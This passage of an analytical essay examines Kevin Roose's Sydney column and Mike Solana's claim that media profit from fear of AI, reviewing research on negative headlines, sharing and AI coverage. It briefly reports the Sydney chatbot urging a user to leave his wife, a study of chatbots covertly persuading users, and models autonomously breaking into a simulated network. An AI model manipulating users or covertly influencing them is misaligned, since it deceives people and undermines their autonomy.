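A year after the chat, Roose complained in a second column, *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, that chatbots had become dull. He called the original column probably the most consequential thing he would ever write. He wrote that other companies had stripped the personality out of their products, and he had heard that engineers at one of them listed "don't break up Kevin Roose's marriage" as their top priority for a release. He thought Microsoft had been right to withdraw Sydney, for the public's sake as well as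 its own, but he regretted that his experience had "fueled such an intense backlash" and persuaded companies that a timid chatbot was the only safe kind. He wanted them to keep the guardrails and "unleash it a little."

A writer trying to spread fear would probably not ask for bolder chatbots. But Roose's regret was about what companies did, and he did not reconsider how he had told the story. He still wrote of a "rogue" AI and of "lawless AI homewreckers", and said that he had "accidentally" had the strangest first date of his life, though he had set out to test the limits. He has kept using such language, and in October 2026, CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* took its headline from his remark that people now face "very intelligent, charming sociopaths".

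### Whether the column's worry came true

Roose wrote in the column that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with these models. He feared instead that they would learn to influence people, sometimes into harmful acts, and might eventually be able to carry out dangerous acts themselves. Solana does not discuss this. He jokingly dismisses a fear of "being sexually harassed by a search tool", which is not the argument Roose made.

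On influence, the evidence from 2026 mostly supports Roose. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Hidden influence looks much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

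Neither result concerns harmful acts, and giving to charity is nearly the opposite of one. The closest evidence on harm comes from people whose delusions chatbots reinforced. In his March 2023 interview, two years before Pirate Wires began arguing about those cases, Roose anticipated something like them when he asked his host to imagine a lonely, depressed or violent user "being egged on by the algorithm".

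The second half of the worry depended on an AI that could do more than talk. In February 2024 Roose noted that chatbots were not conducting large-scale cyberattacks or producing new bioweapons. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and planted no deliberate way in, and the median cost for the newer model was $168. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But in 2023, when hacking into computers was on Sydney's list, Roose could tell his readers that an AI could only talk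 about it.

None of this shows that Sydney wanted anything. The institute gave the models a target, and Velez and colleagues chose what their chatbot would argue for. A program can be good at persuading people or breaking into networks without wanting anything, and a later model's skills are no evidence of why an earlier model said what it did. But Roose's worry didn't depend on Sydney wanting anything, so Solana could not answer it by pointing out that Sydney was a chatbot.

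## Do news outlets profit from fear of AI?

In "Rorschach", his 2018 essay on projection, Solana explained why the media runs frightening stories about AI. "The media has ads to sell, after all," he wrote, adding that horror stories had long sold them successfully.

In his 2023 reply in Pirate Wires, Solana asked why Roose would want to terrify people, and said the answer became clear when Roose recommended his own podcast in the thread. He guessed from the post's 4.2 million impressions that millions or tens of millions of people had heard an embellished version of the story. He ended the reply with "But congratulations on the clicks." However, an impression only means that the post appeared on someone's screen, and it brings the Times money only if that person goes on to the paper or the podcast.

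The argument has three steps:

1. Frightening stories attract more attention than calm ones.
2. News outlets depend on attention for their income.
3. They therefore publish stories that make AI look more dangerous than it is.

Solana also suggests a different motive, hostility to the technology industry, and blames "standard-issue luddite writers" for much of what the bot had to draw on. A reporter who only wanted readers would flatter the industry if that attracted more of them, but one who disliked the industry might write such a story even if it lost readers. Evidence about clicks can therefore test the accusation about attention, but not the one about hostility.

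### Does fear attract readers?

The best-known evidence comes from Upworthy, a website that grew rapidly in the early 2010s by testing its headlines on visitors. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to different people at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, run between January 2013 and April 2015. The study used a standard word list to count negative words, most commonly "wrong", "bad" and "awful". Since all the headlines in a test led to the same story, comparing them separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the news.

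Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms. The average click rate was 1.39%, so if 10,000 people saw a headline, one more negative word would add about three readers to the 139 who would have clicked anyway. That small gain is still worth having for a site with millions of visitors, and adding the word takes the editor no extra effort.

But Solana's argument is about fear, and a one-standard-deviation increase in words associated with fear lowered the odds of a click by 0.7%. Robertson and colleagues had predicted an increase. Sad words raised the odds by about the same amount, and angry words made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing, unlike reading, is public.

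The main result has held up on reanalysis. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reran the original analysis and got the same numbers. When they used two language models to judge what the headlines meant, instead of counting words as the original team had, negative headlines still attracted more clicks, but positive ones no longer attracted fewer.

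Upworthy was an unusual site, though, and its tests are now more than ten years old. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers over 150,000 headline experiments on 398 news platforms around the world. On average, negative wording had no effect on engagement, although results varied greatly between platforms.

Sharing is closer to what happened with Roose's thread. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, counted the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to 95,282 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, the Daily Mail and the New York Post. After adjusting for other features of the articles, they found that negative ones got 91% more shares. On Twitter alone the difference was 34%, or 61% with retweets included. The study was observational, and people may share bad news partly because it is more important.

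In *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) analysed about six million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries and got a different result. Negative posts received about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments, and negativity generally made no difference to sharing. The two findings are compatible because Talaga and colleagues measured responses to the outlets' own posts, while Watson and colleagues counted posts by anyone who linked to an article.

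These results concern news in general, not AI. They give Solana some support on sharing, which is how most people would have come across Roose's thread, but they don't support the idea that an editor can reliably get more readers by putting fear in a headline.

### Does a subscription newspaper need frightening stories?

Solana's remark about ads applies better to a free website than to the Times, which sells subscriptions as well as advertising. A subscription paper has to persuade people to keep paying, so a story that leaves readers feeling cheated may lose the paper more money than it brings in. If a paywall frees Pirate Wires from writing for social networks and advertisers, as Solana argues, it should at least partly free the Times too.

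*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* offers some evidence for this. In experiments with 8,369 people, readers who wanted credible information tended to see negative language in a headline as a sign of manipulation, and they engaged less with it even when the subject was important. The same language could make a headline more appealing to readers who wanted enjoyment. The difference came from the audiences that platforms attract rather than the platforms themselves. People who pay for the Times presumably want credibility more often than Upworthy's visitors did, though the experiments did not compare subscribers with other readers.

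But to find new subscribers, a subscription paper also needs attention from people who do not yet pay. News is only one way to get it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with New York Times CEO Meredith Kopit Levien*, Kopit Levien agreed with the interviewer that the word game Wordle was a way into the paper more broadly. A viral column could also bring people in.

The incentive is easier to see in Roose's career. In his account of leaving the paper, Roose writes that Hard Fork, the podcast he plugged in the thread, began in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. As the audience grew, he and his co-host Casey Newton decided to cover almost nothing but AI. In 2026 he gave up his salary at the Times so that he and Newton could start a media company they would own. Roose's website lists a twice-weekly AI show, made with NPR, under the slogan "The official podcast of the Singularity", a reference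 to the moment when machines surpass human intelligence.

Roose therefore has a direct financial interest in people thinking AI is important, and a stronger one than when he was a salaried columnist. But he doesn't necessarily need them to fear it. He says some Hard Fork listeners were "deathly afraid" of AI, while others were simply interested in it or wanted something light-hearted for their Friday commute.

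### How much AI coverage is about danger?

If fear sold as well as Solana thinks, AI coverage should be full of it. Most researchers who have counted have found something milder.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), covering January 2022 to October 2024, and used GPT-4o to find and classify the harms reported in them. About 38% of the articles reported at least one harm. Of those, half raised social harms, such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third raised legal and rights problems, such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.24% of the articles reporting harms, or less than 3% of all the articles, mentioned threats to humanity's existence or a loss of control over AI.

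Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles on harms compared with 6.8%. This counts against the view that AI doom is a speciality of the Times and the Washington Post. But Allaham and colleagues could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, so newspapers like the Times may be underrepresented.

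Researchers who studied the big American newspapers also found mostly social and economic concerns. For a thesis, Williams (2025) examined 300 articles from 2024, 100 each from the Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, and found that the fearful ones centred on disinformation and job losses. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that the Times and the Journal most often discussed the technology's effects on society and the economy. Williams's result suggests that Solana was right to call disinformation a typical fear of journalists, but that doesn't make the fear unreasonable.

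The coverage is not especially dark in tone either. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, an analysis of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, classed 18.3% as positive and only 5.1% as negative. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles from the same three American papers as Williams and found that they were cautious and covered everyday uses more than speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. However, according to Corvinus University, these articles date from the year before generative AI broke through, so they are little evidence of how the papers covered AI after ChatGPT made it a popular subject.

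The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites an earlier review of 30 studies that also found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The article also criticizes the many sensational stories about killer robots, so a mostly positive press could still produce the kind of story Solana objects to.

Some evidence fits Solana's claim. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) describes a massive increase in AI coverage after the chatbot's launch, with a larger share devoted to dangers and risks. The method cannot establish why coverage changed. Editors may have learned that fear sells, but a powerful new technology had also given them more to worry about. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the Times, a Dutch newspaper and a Brazilian one from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the Sydney column. According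 to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three. Yet Magalhães accuses journalists of serving the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable and giving too little space to people who wanted to resist it.

Counting articles can't show whether the press exaggerates the risk of AI, because that depends on how dangerous AI is. Even mostly negative coverage could understate a large risk. Averages also hide the difference between what newspapers publish and what people see. Watson and colleagues note that negative articles make up a larger share of the news on social media than on news sites, so someone who follows AI mainly through Twitter may get a more frightening impression of the coverage than someone who reads a newspaper.

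### The opposite accusation against Roose

Critics of the technology industry make a similar argument about incentives, but they accuse Roose of being too friendly to AI. Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* responds to his remark on the social network Bluesky that nobody can be a serious critic of AI while "in denial about how useful it is". The writer presents him as a promoter of one industry craze after another, from cryptocurrency to AI, and suggests that he may gain attention, website traffic, access to powerful executives and perhaps a good job with one of them later.

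The writer then doubts that these rewards explain Roose, because most people also care about their dignity. The writer instead suspects that Roose sincerely believes the sensible thing in life is to work out who will win and side with them. The evidence for this is a hostile reading of Roose's career. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* addresses the same worry less personally, using the Times as a case study in how the industry might influence reporting through the people journalists choose to quote.

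The desire for attention could lead a reporter to frighten readers one week and excite them the next, so Solana and Defector might each be right about different articles. But because that desire can explain both a scare story and an advertisement, critics can't use it to predict which one a reporter will write, and they can blame it for any article they dislike.

A financial motive also doesn't show that a story is false. A reporter paid by the click can still report a real fire, and Roose's podcast has no bearing on what the chatbot wrote. Solana could show that the story misled people only through his criticisms of its framing, some of which were good.

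### Solana's own incentives

Solana has similar interests of his own. His marketing job at Founders Fund gives him a professional reason to prefer favourable coverage of technology, and he also profits from attention. Near the top of *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, an April 2023 edition of his newsletter, he jokingly tells readers, "Subscribe, or die," and promises "a few bangers a week" by email. The headline is alarming too. Attacking a well-known Times columnist over a widely known story was also a good way for a small publication to find readers.

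These interests are a reason to check Solana's claims about the industry, but they don't refute him, just as Roose's podcast doesn't refute Roose. They also don't easily explain some of what Solana has written. In "Chaos", he complained that AI companies had no plan beyond building the technology, which a pure advocate for technology investors would be unlikely to do.

### "Bomb the Data Centers"

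The same newsletter complicates Solana's account of where fear of AI comes from. It is about an essay in TIME magazine by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to training large new AI models. Yudkowsky proposed shutting down the big clusters of chips used for training, tracking sales of those chips and, if necessary, destroying a "rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the halt.

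Solana says many of AI's full-time critics are journalists, but the darkest predictions come "from inside the house". He means people who generally like business and technology and know the subject well, especially the Bay Area's self-described rationalist community. He argues that predicting doom has become an "intelligence signal" in the technology industry. In his view, AI is the purest example of intelligence, so anyone who publicly fears it appears to understand something that others don't.

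In this account, people who talk about doom are rewarded with status among clever people, not advertising money. TIME gave Yudkowsky a larger audience, but he had already been making the argument for many years. Even in "Rorschach", Solana had written that technology industry leaders often told the story of the murderous machine. Press coverage may explain how the fear reached so many people, but by his own account the press did not invent it, and a newspaper is doing its job when it reports what insiders believe.

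Solana also doubts that most doomers believe what they say. He compares them to anti-abortion campaigners who call abortion murder but do nothing violent to stop it, and argues that people's behaviour reveals their real beliefs. This argument is weak because someone can sincerely expect a catastrophe and still think violence is wrong or would make things worse. Solana also warns that Yudkowsky's rhetoric could get someone killed, so he should not treat restraint as a sign of insincerity.

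His historical example is better, though he admits it is only one anecdote. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the Earth's atmosphere, and other brilliant people took him seriously, but the fear was mistaken. The episode shows that experts can be wrong about a new technology, but not how often they are wrong or whether they are wrong about AI.

Solana concedes a lot to the other side. He agrees with Yudkowsky that a sufficiently advanced AI would be too intelligent to predict. He writes that the doomers' broad criticism, that building something nobody can understand is dangerous and stupid, "resonates" with him, and he wants much more transparency from the companies. He rejects the doomers' certainty and the proposed airstrikes. He says he would change his mind if he saw "real evidence of actual, impending, literal apocalypse". That standard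 is demanding because evidence of an already impending apocalypse might come too late to be useful.

### Data centres and the "anti-AI movement"

Pirate Wires later extended its criticism beyond chatbots and doom with an article disputing that data centres were causing a water crisis. Up to October 2024, at least, environmental damage was a minor theme in AI news. Allaham and colleagues found it in only 1.86% of the articles that reported harms, the lowest share of the six categories they compared, even though the category covered energy, carbon emissions and mining as well as water. Any wave of alarm about water must have come afterwards. Whether a data centre strains the local supply depends on how much water it uses and how much the area has, not on reporters' motives.

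On 28 August 2026 Solana posted that journalists had tried to build an anti-AI movement while Americans happily used chatbots. If he is right that the public took so little notice, frightening stories may have sold papers but did not persuade many people. People can also find a chatbot helpful at work and still fear that AI will take their job or help a criminal imitate their voice.

One international comparison suggests that the public is more worried about AI than the press. Carma, a media-monitoring company, analysed 12,000 articles from 500 outlets and surveyed 6,300 people in 19 markets. According to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, 57% of the coverage was optimistic, while the public had concerns about cybercrime, deepfakes and misuse. In most of the markets, the coverage was more positive about AI than the public was. Carma sells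 this kind of research to companies, and its survey is not a measure of American opinion.
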